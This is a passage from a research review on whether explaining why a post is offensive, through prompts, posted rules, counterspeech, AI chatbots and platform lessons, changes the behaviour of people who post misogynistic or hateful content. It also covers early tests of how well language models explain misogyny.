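People were also most likely to revise or delete a reply the first time they saw a prompt, and became more likely to send it unchanged with each later prompt. Katsaros and colleagues designed the prompt for people who post in anger and might regret it, but frequent offenders responded to their first prompt much like everyone else, which suggests that they too are sometimes willing to reconsider.

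This trial is most useful as a baseline for judging explanations of misogyny. It shows that an interruption can reduce offensive posting by about 6% without giving any reason, so an explanation has to achieve a larger reduction before any of the effect can be attributed to its reasons. Katsaros and colleagues recommend testing different messages, but their trial tested only one.

Other platforms have tried similar prompts. Grüning and Kamin (2025), in *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety*, cite a 2020 study by Goldberg that found a 12.5% increase in civil comments. Reddit moderators can now use the feature evaluated in *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) to write rules that send a message to a user who is still drafting, prevent the post, or do both. The version on Reddit looks for patterns, such as a title that doesn't end in a question mark. A rule's message could explain why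 a community bans a particular slur, but a pattern won't catch an insinuation about whether women can lead.

### Posting the rules in advance

A platform can also state its norms before anybody breaks them, which avoids accusing people and reaches those who would never have triggered a filter. J. Nathan Matias (2019) tested this on r/science, a large Reddit community for discussing research, by randomly choosing which discussions displayed a message at the top stating the rules and that moderators enforced them.

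Newcomers were about eight percentage points more likely to follow the rules where the message appeared, and much more likely to take part. In *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions*, Grüning, Kamin and colleagues (2024) put the increase in participation at 70% and suggest that newcomers felt surer of what to write and less afraid of abuse. This matters for women who stay out of hostile discussions, although Matias did not measure the effect on women separately.

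Kim, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *Promoting Online Civility Through Platform Architecture*, tested guidelines on Nextdoor and found less consistent results. When a post attracted 70 comments, Nextdoor invited its author to create a separate group for the topic. In half of these groups, chosen at random, new members saw a page with four short guidelines before they entered. The researchers based the guidelines on ideas from procedural justice theory, such as respect and neutrality.

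Members reported 0.33% of the comments in groups with guidelines, compared with 0.72% in groups without them. But students who read 2,000 of the comments, without knowing which groups they came from, rated slightly fewer as civil in the groups with guidelines (54% against 59%) and about the same share as uncivil in both.

One explanation is that the guidelines changed readers more than writers. People who have just read a page about respect and fairness might be less willing to report a neighbour. Chance could also explain some of the difference. Nextdoor assigned whole groups to the two conditions, but the researchers' tests treated every comment as independent, even comments in the same argument. Reports were so rare that a few quarrelsome groups could have produced much of the difference.

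Both trials compared rules with no rules, so they don't show whether a rule works better when it comes with a reason. Most of the people who read the rules had not broken them, so they had no offence to reconsider.

### Replies from other users

A stranger who replies to a hateful post can give a reason specific to that post. Kevin Munger tested replies from strangers in a Twitter experiment, which Wood and colleagues included in their review of confrontation. He found White men who had directed a racist slur at other users and replied to them from accounts he controlled, reminding them that such language hurts real people. He varied whether the account appeared to belong to a White or a Black man and whether it had many followers.

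Use of the slur clearly fell only among men criticised by a White man with many followers. Everyone else received the same reason, but from someone they may have cared less about. This supports the theory that people follow norms that come from their own group, and fits poorly with the idea that a good reason works by itself. Munger found no effect after two months.

Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, compared replies that appealed to empathy, used humour or warned of consequences among 1,350 Twitter users who had posted xenophobic messages. Only the empathetic replies had consistent effects. People who received them were more likely to delete the original tweet and posted less xenophobic text over the next four weeks. They also tweeted less overall, which may explain part of the reduction.

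Michał Bilewicz and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence against hate*, used software to find personal attacks on Reddit and a bot to reply to them. They reported that verbal aggression fell afterwards. However, Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, describe the evidence on simply expressing disapproval as mixed, citing this experiment among others.

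Their own trial came closer than any of these to separating the effect of giving a reason from the effect of expressing disapproval. Between November 2021 and January 2022, the researchers replied publicly to people in the United States who had posted xenophobic tweets. Some replies only expressed disapproval, saying that the writer shouldn't use such language and that Twitter is nicer when people are respectful. Each of the others made the harm concrete by asking the writer either to imagine reading the tweet as a member of the group it attacked, to remember the last time someone had attacked them on Twitter, or to consider a friend of the person replying who had received such tweets and felt hurt.

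The researchers then checked how many of the 2,102 writers had deleted the tweet after four weeks:

| Reply | Writers | Deleted the tweet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 632 | 5.1% |
| Disapproval only | 377 | 6.6% |
| Appeal to the target's perspective | 1,093 | 8.7% |

Writers were more likely to delete a tweet after a reply that described the harm than after no reply, and chance is an unlikely explanation. The comparison with replies that only expressed disapproval matters more here, because both groups knew that somebody objected. An extra 2.1% of writers deleted the tweet when the reply also described the harm, but chance could easily explain a difference of that size. None of the three approaches clearly did better than disapproval alone. The difference is in favour of explanations, but it is too imprecise to show whether they add anything to disapproval.

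Asking people to remember being attacked themselves seemed to work slightly better than the other two approaches, though the differences between the three could be due to chance. Gennaro and colleagues suggest that a person's own memory may be more powerful in a tweet, which leaves little room for a story about somebody else. An assistant could try the same with Mark by asking whether anyone has ever dismissed his work because of his mood.

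The replies persuaded some writers to delete a tweet, but it is less clear whether they changed what the writers posted afterwards. Over the next four weeks, xenophobic tweets made up 0.6% of all tweets in the control group and 0.3% in the group that received only disapproval. The share was also lower than the control group's in the group that received appeals to perspective, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

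Deleting a tweet doesn't require changing one's mind either. The replies were public, so a writer might have deleted a tweet to avoid embarrassment or end an argument. Of the writers' 418 responses, 13 were apologetic, 180 defended the message or attacked the critic, and the rest were neutral. People who felt ashamed may have deleted the tweet without replying, but 13 apologies are not much evidence of persuasion.

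The replies also seemed to affect other users. Tweets that received an appeal to perspective got an average of 0.9 likes, compared with 2.0 in the control group. Some of this difference arose because the researchers counted deleted tweets as having no likes. If bystanders also gave fewer likes, a public reply has an advantage over a private explanation to Mark.

The researchers left out tweets that looked humorous or sarcastic. This sensibly avoided confronting people over jokes they hadn't meant seriously, but much implicit misogyny is expressed through humour or sarcasm. A man who posts a joke about women drivers can answer an appeal to empathy by saying that the critic has no sense of humour.

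### Replies written by AI

Human critics usually reuse a few stock messages because writing a new reply to every hateful post takes too long. A language model can tailor each reply, which should help because a specific reply can tell people why their own post is offensive. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, tested this with 2,664 Twitter users who had posted hate speech.

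The trial used a two-by-two design with an extra group that received no reply. Each reply came either from a fixed list or from Llama 3, an open model from Meta, which wrote it for the particular post. Replies either appealed to empathy or warned of consequences. The researchers then followed the users for two weeks and recorded deletions, further hateful posts and changes in the toxicity of their language.

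The generic warnings significantly reduced hate speech, but the tailored replies did not and may have made things worse. This is the most discouraging result for anyone who wants AI to explain misogyny to the people who post it. Warnings of the kind that worked, such as "Such posts can damage your personal and professional reputation", appeal to the writer's own interests rather than to the post's effect on others.

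The trial tested tailoring and didn't compare explanations with replies that lack them, since both versions could mention harm or consequences. Bär and colleagues suggest that people may spot a tailored message as AI-written more easily and feel deceived, which would be understandable because the accounts posed as ordinary users. Mark would know that he was talking to an assistant and had asked for its help. Llama 3 is also an old model, and a better one might write replies that are more convincing or harder to recognise as AI-written.

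The trial's results also conflict with those of the 2021 experiment on empathy, in which warnings had no consistent effect. Both teams worked on Twitter, and Bär and colleagues modelled their generic messages on the earlier ones. The platform changed hands between the two studies, and the samples and outcomes differed, but the simplest explanation may be that one short reply has such a small effect that chance partly determines which version appears to work best.

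A newer study, *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026), is more favourable to tailoring. It compares replies that take into account the user's profile, the conversation or the community's norms. But it measures how people rate the replies, not how offenders behave after receiving them. In Kiritchenko and colleagues' experiment on stereotypes, such ratings did not predict which replies reduced bias, so the field trial deserves more weight.

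### Conversations with a chatbot

AI dialogues have reduced belief in conspiracy theories, perhaps because the AI could answer people's objections, which isn't possible when an offender gets only a single reply. *Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a conversation also helps people who have broken a platform's rules.

They worked with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities, including r/aww, which is for pictures of cute animals, and r/india. When moderators removed a comment and Perspective also rated it as toxic, the researchers invited its author to talk to a chatbot. They invited 7,393 people, of whom 893 agreed. They then randomly assigned these volunteers, who were not paid, to a chatbot or to a control group that heard nothing more.

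The researchers ran the trial in two waves. From August to December 2023, each chatbot quoted a person's removed comment, asked why they had written it, and tried to help them understand why it was inappropriate. One chatbot had no further instructions about style, another told stories about the dangers of toxic comments, and the third explained which community rules and norms the comment had broken.

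Many of these conversations went badly. People defended their comments, often saying the other person had started it, and found the bots condescending. "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?" one asked. From December 2023 to April 2024, the researchers therefore tried gentler bots, which were meant to sound casual and didn't focus on the removed comment. These bots opened by asking either what makes an online conversation productive or whether the person had ever behaved online in a way they weren't proud of.

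| | Wave 1: discuss the removed comment | Wave 2: reflect in general |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | 1,995 | 5,398 |
| Agreed to take part | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with some self-reflection | 12% | 34% |
| Conversations with some hostility | 29% | 11% |

Some participants in Wave 2 wrote long, candid messages about loneliness, anger or their upbringing, and others asked for advice and thanked the bot. This doesn't prove that the gentler bots caused the improvement, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to waves. An invitation to discuss a removed comment attracts people who want to argue, while an invitation to talk about online behaviour in general may attract people who are already thoughtful. The later conversations also used GPT-4 more often than the earlier ones, which relied more on the older GPT-3.5.

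The gentler bots also moved away from explaining. The Wave 1 bots better test the kind of explanation relevant to Mark, because they discussed a particular text and said what was wrong with it, but they were worse than the gentler bots at getting people to reflect. A developer might combine the two approaches by first asking Mark what worries him about Priya and then discussing the word "emotional", but this trial did not test that combination.

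### What the offenders did next

Over the following four weeks, the researchers tracked how much the participants posted, how toxic their comments were and whether moderators removed any more of them. No chatbot had a statistically significant effect on any of these measures. The results for further removals were typical:

| Chatbot | People | Change in share with another removal | 95% confidence interval |
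|---|---|---|---|
| Explains, with no set style | 106 | −1.5 points | −14 to +11 |
| Tells stories | 98 | −7.2 points | −20 to +6 |
| Explains rules and norms | 101 | +1.2 points | −12 to +14 |
| Asks about productive conversations | 135 | +1.3 points | −9 to +11 |
| Asks about behaviour they weren't proud of | 113 | −1.0 point | −11 to +9 |

People who had reflected during the conversation didn't improve more than those who hadn't. Those who reflected may have told the bot what they thought was expected, or they may have been sincere but unable to keep to their intentions in the next argument. Many participants said they already knew that their comments were toxic, so they did not lack the knowledge that an explanation can supply. Some enjoyed writing the comments, and others thought the target deserved them.

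This trial has the most relevant comparison in this section. Moderators had removed a comment from every participant, and only some participants then discussed it with a chatbot. In Wave 1, even the control group had received an invitation saying that an algorithm had flagged a removed comment as toxic, which was effectively a notice. The trial therefore compared an explanation with a notice after a block, which the first section described as the cleanest test of whether reasons help.

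The trial also can't show what an explanation would do without a removal, because participants heard the reasons only after moderators had removed their content. If being caught had already persuaded some people to behave better, the chatbot had less room to improve their behaviour. Mark can still choose what to do with his draft, and these participants no longer had that choice, a difference that matters if self-determination theory is right.

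About 88% of the people invited did not take part. The researchers randomised people after they had agreed, so this doesn't bias the comparison, but the results apply only to offenders willing to talk to a bot about their behaviour. Participants with a more toxic history were more likely to become hostile in the conversation. A platform that made such conversations compulsory, for example as a condition of lifting a ban, would reach more of the worst offenders and could expect more hostility.

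The conversations were often short, with a median of three messages from each side, and some people in the chatbot groups never answered the opening question. The chatbots used models that are now several generations old and instructions only a paragraph long. Newer models would probably sound less condescending and handle objections better, but it is uncertain whether this would change behaviour, since people who had good conversations with the old models posted no better afterwards.

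The measures may also have hidden some improvement. The researchers started the four-week count when moderators removed the comment, so anything a person posted in the same quarrel before the bot contacted them was counted as if it came after the bot's message. They also counted later removals in that community for any reason, so someone who had stopped insulting people but had an off-topic post removed would look like a repeat offender.

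### How many people a trial needs

The lack of a significant effect could mean that the conversations had no effect or that the trial was too small to detect one. A sample-size calculation helps distinguish between these possibilities.

Suppose that 20% of offenders normally reoffend and that an explanation reduces this to 18.8%. This is a relative reduction of 6%, about what Twitter's prompt achieved for offensive replies. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a trial needs this many people in each group:

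n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.188 × 0.812) ÷ (0.20 − 0.188)² ≈ 17,000

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. The last term is the square of the difference the trial has to detect, so halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Detecting a fall from 20% to 19.4% would take about 69,000 people in each group.

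Reoffending was much more common among the Reddit participants. In Wave 2, moderators removed another comment from about 58% of the control group within four weeks. A 6% relative reduction from that level is 3.5 percentage points, which is easier to detect than 1.2 points, but detecting it would still take about 3,200 people in each group. Wave 2 had about 250 in each, with the two chatbot groups combined, so the trial had little chance of detecting an effect as small as that of Twitter's prompt.

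The trial could have detected a much larger effect. When the researchers pooled the chatbots within each wave, the confidence intervals for the change in removals ran from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 8 in Wave 1, and from a fall of 8 to a rise of 9 in Wave 2. The AI dialogues about conspiracy theories reduced belief by about a fifth. A similar proportional fall in removals would have been about 14 points in Wave 1 and 12 in Wave 2, which is outside both intervals, though only narrowly in Wave 1. The results therefore suggest that a short conversation does not change offenders' behaviour as much as the conspiracy dialogues changed paid volunteers' beliefs, but a modest benefit remains possible.

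That benefit could still be worth having. If a million people a year had a comment removed and 20% reoffended, a fall to 18.8% would mean 12,000 fewer repeat offenders. But university researchers would find it hard to recruit 34,000 people for a two-group trial. They would have to invite about 280,000 offenders at the 12% response rate that Foote and colleagues achieved. Twitter enrolled 219,052 people in six weeks without inviting anyone, because it could show its prompt to people who were about to send an offensive reply.

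## Observational studies of users whose posts were removed

A trial that could detect a small benefit from explanations would need tens of thousands of offenders, and platforms moderate far more people than that. Alsup (2026) reports in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* that a removal message replaced more than 204 million Reddit posts in the first half of 2025. Researchers can use such records to compare what people posted after receiving different responses. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes most research on moderation's effects as after-the-fact work of this kind. Much of the work on explanations concerns Reddit, where moderators often post their reasons publicly. Grüning and Katsaros note in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* that platforms usually release only totals.

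These studies cover very large numbers of real offenders, but nobody randomly assigned which users received an explanation. Explanations can therefore look more effective than they are, because people often calm down on their own and moderators choose whom to reason with.

### Improvement that would have happened anyway

Suppose a man breaks a forum's rules in 2% of his comments on ordinary days and in 20% on bad days, and one day in ten is bad. Over the long run, 3.8% of his comments break the rules. If a moderator removes a rule-breaking comment, the chance that he wrote it on a bad day is slightly more than half, so his expected rate for that day is about 11.5%. His expected rate for the following week is about 3.8%. A researcher who compared the two rates would see a fall of two thirds even if the man never noticed the removal, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

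In *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, Kumar Bhargav Srinivasan and colleagues studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Moderators removed 22,788 comments between January 2015 and March 2018. For 2,752 of these removals, the researchers first compared the ten comments each person wrote before and after. After the removal, people broke the rules less, swore less and won more arguments. But rule-breaking had been rising right up to the removal, so the moderators may simply have stepped in at the worst point of a quarrel.

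The researchers used delays in moderation to separate the effect of the removal from that of the quarrel. About 40% of removals took more than two hours, and some people kept commenting in the meantime, unaware that their comment would be removed. Say a moderator removes Anna's comment after three hours and Ben's after four, and both write other comments during the first three hours and again during the fourth. In the fourth hour, only Anna's comment has been removed, but both have had the same time to calm down. If Anna's behavior improves more than Ben's, the removal is probably the reason.

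Rule-breaking fell among the Annas but not among the Bens, both in the original thread (1,139 pairs) and elsewhere in the community (775 pairs). The fall in swearing was no longer statistically significant, and neither was the improvement in winning arguments outside the original thread. Some of the apparent effect of moderation in the simpler comparison may therefore have come from people cooling off.

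This is good evidence that removal itself can improve behaviour, though only in the next comment. The design only covers people who comment often enough to post during the delay, and they broke the rules more than most. It also leaves out people who quit the community, and quitting was somewhat more common after a removal.

The study provides much less evidence about explanations. A ChangeMyView moderator usually replies to a removed comment with the reason and instructions for appealing, and a third removal within six months brings a temporary ban. Anna has therefore received a block, an explanation and an implied threat of a ban, while Ben has received none of these.

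### The line between hiding and deleting on Facebook

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, dealt with the problem of bad days differently. Facebook's software scored each comment on how likely it was to break the policy on violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from readers unless they had changed a setting to show all comments. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment and warned its author.

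Comments that score just above a threshold are much like those that score just below it, and the people who wrote them are probably similar too. Comparing the two groups is therefore almost like running a small randomised trial near the threshold. This method is called a regression discontinuity design. The design here is "fuzzy" because user reports and other software also affected what Facebook removed, so crossing the threshold made deletion much more likely but did not guarantee it.

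The researchers, one of whom worked at Meta, had data on 412 million comments that 1.3 million American adults posted in the summer of 2022. People whose comments Facebook deleted broke the rules less over the following weeks. They also posted less at first, but they continued to break the rules less as their activity gradually recovered, so it is unlikely that they improved only because they were posting less. Hiding a comment had small and statistically insignificant effects.

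The difference in results between deleting and hiding comments can't be attributed to the warning alone. Only users whose comments were deleted received a warning, but deletion also removed the comment for everyone, whereas a determined reader could still find a hidden one. Users who had recently broken a rule also received a one-day suspension when their comment was deleted. Because deletion, warnings and suspensions all started at the same score, Facebook would have had to delete some comments without sending a warning to isolate its effect.

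The software also rated comments near the deletion threshold as worse than those near the hiding threshold, and the two groups of users may respond differently to moderation. Even a test that isolated the warning's effect would have compared sending a notice with sending none, so it wouldn't have shown what effect adding reasons would have.

Deletion also reduced rule-breaking by other people in the same thread, provided the thread had no more than 20 comments when Facebook intervened. These people saw no sign of the deletion, so a warning or explanation can't have improved their behavior. Perhaps there was less to provoke them, or whoever wrote the deleted comment had stopped provoking others. For a public forum, this is a benefit of blocking that an explanation under a visible comment might not provide.

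The policy on violence and incitement would cover a threat against a woman. Mark's email wouldn't come near either threshold.

### Who receives a reason

Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, compared removals that came with a reason and removals that didn't, which neither of these earlier studies did. They used a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. They sorted the explanations by topic with software and found that many taught people the norms of the community. People who received explanations were less likely to have another post removed later, and explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

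This comes close to the comparison in the bottom row of the two-by-two table, since moderators had removed a post either way. But some people in the "no explanation" group probably didn't know that their post had been removed. Reddit doesn't automatically tell people when a moderator removes their post, and most communities choose not to tell them either. People can still see the post on their own profile, so they may find out only when they don't see it on the community's front page. The benefit that Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert found could therefore come from the reasons or from learning about the removal at all.

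A bigger difficulty is that moderators choose who gets an explanation. In a discussion of the study on the forum MetaFilter, one Reddit moderator described becoming "much more selective about when I provide explanations", partly because some people reply with obscenities or argue over every decision. If a moderator explains the rules to polite newcomers and silently removes abuse, the people who got explanations will behave better even if none of them read the explanations. Another participant asked whether moderators had simply become good at spotting the cases that would go well.

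The result for bots is slight evidence that the benefit doesn't come entirely from moderators choosing who gets an explanation. A bot that explains its removals does so for everyone who triggers its rule. If selection by moderators accounted for the whole benefit, human explanations should have looked better than automated ones, and they didn't. But moderators tend to give bots simple rules, such as requiring a tag, that people can easily follow once they know about them. The study also covered only posts that start a discussion, not the comments underneath, where most arguments happen.

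The companion study *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after their posts were removed. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, 37% didn't understand why it had happened, and 29% expressed some frustration. People who had read the community's guidelines or received an explanation were more likely to think the removal fair and to say they would post again.

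The 37% figure suggests that lack of knowledge is a common problem, at least with rules such as staying on topic. But a man who is told what is wrong with his joke about women may understand the objection and still reject it. Some respondents had even set out to annoy the moderators.

In a newer study, *Balancing Acts*, Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu found a similar pattern in later behaviour when they analysed more than 99,000 posts by about 10,000 users in 40 Reddit communities. After a removal, people broke the rules less and their later posts received more upvotes. The effects were stronger when people also received explanations or guidelines, according to Alsup in the University of Florida's account of the research. Users also seemed to learn from seeing moderators remove other people's posts.

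Shan and Qiu used difference-in-differences. For example, if rule-breaking fell from 30% to 20% among people with a removal and from 12% to 10% among people without one, this method would attribute 8 points of the 10-point drop to the removal. It accounts for anything that affects everybody, such as a change in Reddit's policies. By itself, it doesn't account for regression to the mean, because only the people with a removal entered the comparison when their behavior was unusually bad.

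That objection applies less to the extra benefit of explanations, since everyone who might have received one had just had a post removed. The estimate still depends on who received them, because communities that explain removals probably also have clearer rules and more patient moderators. The same bias could have produced the results of both this study and the earlier one, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

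Public explanations may also affect people who haven't broken any rule. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) covers 85.5 million posts by 5.9 million users over 13 months in r/science and r/AskReddit. The researchers matched users who had seen a removal explanation with similar users who hadn't. Those who had seen one later posted more and interacted more with others.

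Matching makes the two groups alike only in what the researchers could measure. Bystanders have to read the replies to a removed post to see the explanation, and reading them may be a sign of growing interest in the community. The study measured how active bystanders were. More activity is welcome on r/science, where an explanation might concern a missing source, but an explanation of a sexist comment could have a different effect. In Sasse and Grossklags's experiment, publicly criticising a deleted comment made sexism seem more common in the group.

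### How Zhou and colleagues scored eleven million removals

In the largest of these studies, Zhou and colleagues examined which explanations are associated with better behaviour. They collected 11.8 million removal messages that named a Reddit user, covering 9.3 million people and 61,261 communities from January 2021 to December 2025. Because everyone in the data received a message, the study can compare kinds of explanation but can't show whether explaining works better than removing a post silently.

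The researchers gave each person three scores between 0 and 1. Self-censorship depends on how much less someone posted after the removal. They divided the number of posts afterwards by the number before, counting the removed post, and took the logarithm, x. The score is then

self-censorship = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1.443 × (x + 1.846)))

It reaches 0.5 when a person's posting falls to about 16% of its earlier level, a steeper drop than 95% of Reddit users show in an ordinary month.

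Resistance depends on r, the number of further removals divided by the sum of later posts and further removals:

resistance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−20 × (r − 0.5)))

(The paper prints 0.2 in this formula where its text gives 20, but only 20 fits the median score it reports.) Compliance is whatever remains:

compliance = (1 − self-censorship) × (1 − resistance)

Working through the formulas for someone who had posted ten times, including the removed post, gives these scores:

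| What the person does next | Self-censorship | Resistance | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts ten times, no further removals | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Posts ten times, three further removals | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Posts ten times, ten further removals | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Posts once, no further removals | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

The scoring hardly distinguishes a person who never offends again from one who has three more posts removed. It identifies people who constantly have posts removed, so it would miss most of the improvement that an explanation could plausibly bring. It also counts leaving the community as a failure, which makes sense for a newcomer who got the format wrong, but the women in a community may be glad if a misogynist posts less.

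### Why bots did better than people

Bots sent 86% of the messages. People who heard from a bot scored higher on compliance than those who heard from a moderator's personal account (by 0.045) or from a shared account for the whole moderation team (by 0.078). They were also less likely to withdraw. People who heard from a shared account scored highest on self-censorship.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that people feel less threatened by a bot because it seems to apply a rule without judging them. It is unclear whether a shared account is human or automated, and appealing to it may seem hopeless. If Zhou and colleagues are right, an AI assistant might have an advantage over a human critic, at least while it sounds like it is applying a rule. The confrontation experiments showed no such advantage for computers.

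Another possible explanation is that human moderators dealt with many more of the difficult cases. More than half of the bots' messages concerned account issues, such as an account being too new or having too few upvotes to post in that community, which a user can resolve by waiting. Only 0.5% of the bots' messages concerned harmful or illegal content, compared with about 4% of those from personal accounts and 7% of those from shared accounts.

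This can't be the full explanation, because bots did better within every category of violation, and their lead was larger for harmful content than for formatting mistakes. But cases within a category also differ. Bots catch banned words, which leaves people to deal with the insinuations that bots miss and the users who deny making them. Those users might have resisted the message whether a bot or a person sent it.

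### When a longer explanation goes with more resistance

Zhou and colleagues also measured the wording of the messages. They used software that counts words by category, grouped features that tend to occur together, and tested whether each group was associated with more or less resistance. The table gives some of the results. Positive figures mean more resistance.

| Feature of the message | Account issues | Harmful or illegal content |
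|---|---|---|
| Length and elaboration | +0.19 | +0.90 |
| Numbers combined with social words | +0.34 | +1.14 |
| Friendly, direct address | +0.31 | +0.71 |
| Exclamation marks and caring words | −0.32 | −1.05 |

Longer messages were associated with more resistance in every category, and with much more after serious violations. Wording with many logical connectives was associated with less resistance after formatting mistakes, so the abstract's claim that elaborated explanations reduce resistance in routine cases holds for that kind of wording but not for length. The researchers suspect that a long justification makes people feel they are in serious trouble, which provokes reactance. They recommend short, kind messages for serious violations and reasoned guidance for procedural ones.

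Across all violations, messages that used more causal and explanatory language were associated with less resistance (−0.23), so the preceding result doesn't mean that reasons backfire. Longer messages were associated with more resistance (+0.27), but a message can give a reason without being long. The explanation Mark received in the first section is two sentences long, and this evidence suggests that an assistant should hesitate to add a third.

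Even that advice holds only if the wording caused the behaviour. Moderators may write their longest messages to people who have already argued with them. Long stock messages may also come from strict communities, which remove more posts from everyone and so record more "resistance". People who stay because of a friendly message have more chances to break a rule than people who leave, which may be why direct, positive address was associated with both less withdrawal and more resistance. Of the 480 differences between violations that the researchers tested, only 33 remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

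The conclusion about serious violations is also the hardest to apply to misogyny. Zhou and colleagues write that such violations can be stopped but not easily changed through wording, because few features of a message were associated with better behaviour afterwards. But only about 1% of the messages concerned harmful or illegal content, a category that combines harmful or malicious content with copyright infringement, sexting and sexual content involving minors. None of the study's categories names sexism, hate speech or insults. It is therefore unclear from the study whether a man who had posted a demeaning joke would react like the people in this category or like someone who broke a community's rule about topics.

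### Lessons in place of a strike

Meta and YouTube offer offenders a short course in addition to a removal message. Meta first offered it in the summer of 2024 to people who use Facebook's professional tools. That December, it extended the offer to other Facebook users and began introducing it on Instagram. According to Meta's *Expanding our focus on better explaining our policies* (2024), the company still removes the post, but for most first violations the user can then appeal or choose "Remove the Warning", which opens a short lesson on the relevant policy. Finishing the lesson erases the strike and any restrictions that came with it. Users can do this once in 12 months.

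Meta doesn't let users erase strikes for the most serious violations, such as sexual exploitation, the sale of high-risk drugs and the glorification of dangerous organisations. It is unclear from these examples whether a user could erase a strike for a misogynistic post.

Turner (2025), in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, another Meta publication, reports that more than 7.1 million Facebook users and 730,000 Instagram users were eligible for the lesson over three months in the first half of 2025. Of those who started it, 80% on Facebook and 85% on Instagram finished. These rates are high for a voluntary lesson, although the reward surely helped. But Turner doesn't give the number who started. If one in ten eligible Facebook users did, only 8% of those eligible finished the lesson.

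Meta says people who erased their first strike became less likely to break the same policy again and more likely to say they understood its decisions. It also reports a 15% increase in people who felt they better understood its policies and enforcement. Meta published no reoffending rates and no details of the comparison group.

The comparison matters because people choose whether to take the lesson. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 offenders are careless and have a 10% chance of reoffending, while the other 400 mean what they post and have a 40% chance. Half of the careless offenders and a tenth of the others finish the lesson. Even if the lesson has no effect, about 14% of those who finish it will reoffend, compared with 26% of the rest. The company could truthfully report that people who completed the lesson were about half as likely to reoffend as those who didn't.

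In 2019, when YouTube relied on strikes and email notices, its *Making our strikes system clear and consistent* reported that 94% of people who received a first strike never got a second. YouTube introduced an optional course in 2023, and the announcement, *An update to Community Guidelines warnings*, reported that more than 80% of creators who received a warning never broke its policies again. So even without a lesson, most first offenders stop after a notice or were never going to offend again. If a company announced that 85% of the people who took its lesson never broke the rules again, that would not be evidence that the lesson worked.

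Both schemes also change the penalty as well as teaching the user. Meta erases the strike as soon as the user finishes the lesson, so the user has less to fear from another violation. YouTube removes the warning only if the user finishes the course and then goes 90 days without breaking the same policy, and breaking it within that time brings a strike. A creator might follow the policy for 90 days to clear the warning, regardless of what the course taught. Before the change, warnings stayed on a channel for life, so creators didn't have this incentive.

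Meta could settle the question with little effort. It could withhold the lesson from some eligible users at random, erase their strikes anyway, and compare their later violations with those of everyone who was offered the lesson, including people who ignored it. Withholding the lesson from one in fifty eligible Facebook users for three months would give a comparison group of about 142,000 people, twice the number needed, by the calculation in the previous section, to detect a fall in reoffending from 20% to 19.4%.

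## Tests of how well language models explain misogyny

Meta's lessons explain Meta's own rules, and the company can check the wording before users see it. A language model commenting on Mark's email has to infer what "too emotional to lead" implies about women, and Mark reads the answer immediately. If the explanation is wrong, he may believe something false or start ignoring the assistant. Researchers have therefore tested whether models can correctly explain what is wrong with a misogynistic text, which is a separate question from whether the explanation changes anyone.

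### Labels and implied claims

*HARM* (Vecchi, Britto and colleagues, 2026) lists ten collections of hateful text made for this purpose, and seven rely mainly on highlighting the offending words. If an assistant highlighted "emotional" in Mark's email, he would know which word was a problem but not why.

For Social Bias Frames (2020), Maarten Sap and colleagues instead asked people to write, in plain words, which group a post was about and what it implied about that group. The collection contains more than 34,000 of these implications about roughly a thousand groups. Mark's sentence might get the entry "women are too emotional to hold authority", which is already most of an explanation. Much of the later research on explaining misogyny draws on this collection.

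In the 2023 SemEval competition, which supplied the categories that might cover Mark's email, explaining why a comment was sexist meant giving it a more specific label. Trained annotators, all of them women, labelled 20,000 comments from the social networks Reddit and Gab for Kirk and colleagues. The organisers scored competitors with F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. The top score was 0.87 for deciding whether a comment was sexist, but only 0.73 for choosing among four categories and 0.56 for choosing among eleven finer types. Even a correct label such as "descriptive attack" is closer to a notice than an explanation, since it doesn't show how the rule applies to the writer's words.

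The ten best systems all misjudged the same 162 of the 4,000 test comments, and about 62% of these were sexist comments that they missed. Many of the missed comments were jokes or backhanded compliments. The comments they wrongly flagged as sexist included complaints about sexism and criticism of something one woman had done. Mark's complaint would be that kind of criticism if he had written only that Priya shouted at two people last week.

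### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

In *Language is Scary when Over-Analyzed*, Arianna Muti and colleagues asked two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, to write out the unstated claim behind each misogynistic message and then classify the message as misogynistic or not. In the 300 answers the researchers checked by hand, the models got the claim wrong about half the time in English and two thirds of the time in Italian.

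Sarcasm caused many of the English mistakes. One man joked that his wife gets angry when he calls her pet names such as "sandwich making machine", and the model's output stated that the text made no generalisation about women. In Italian, the models often lacked background knowledge. A commenter compared a singer with Moana Pozzi, and the model missed the insult because it didn't identify Pozzi as a porn actress.

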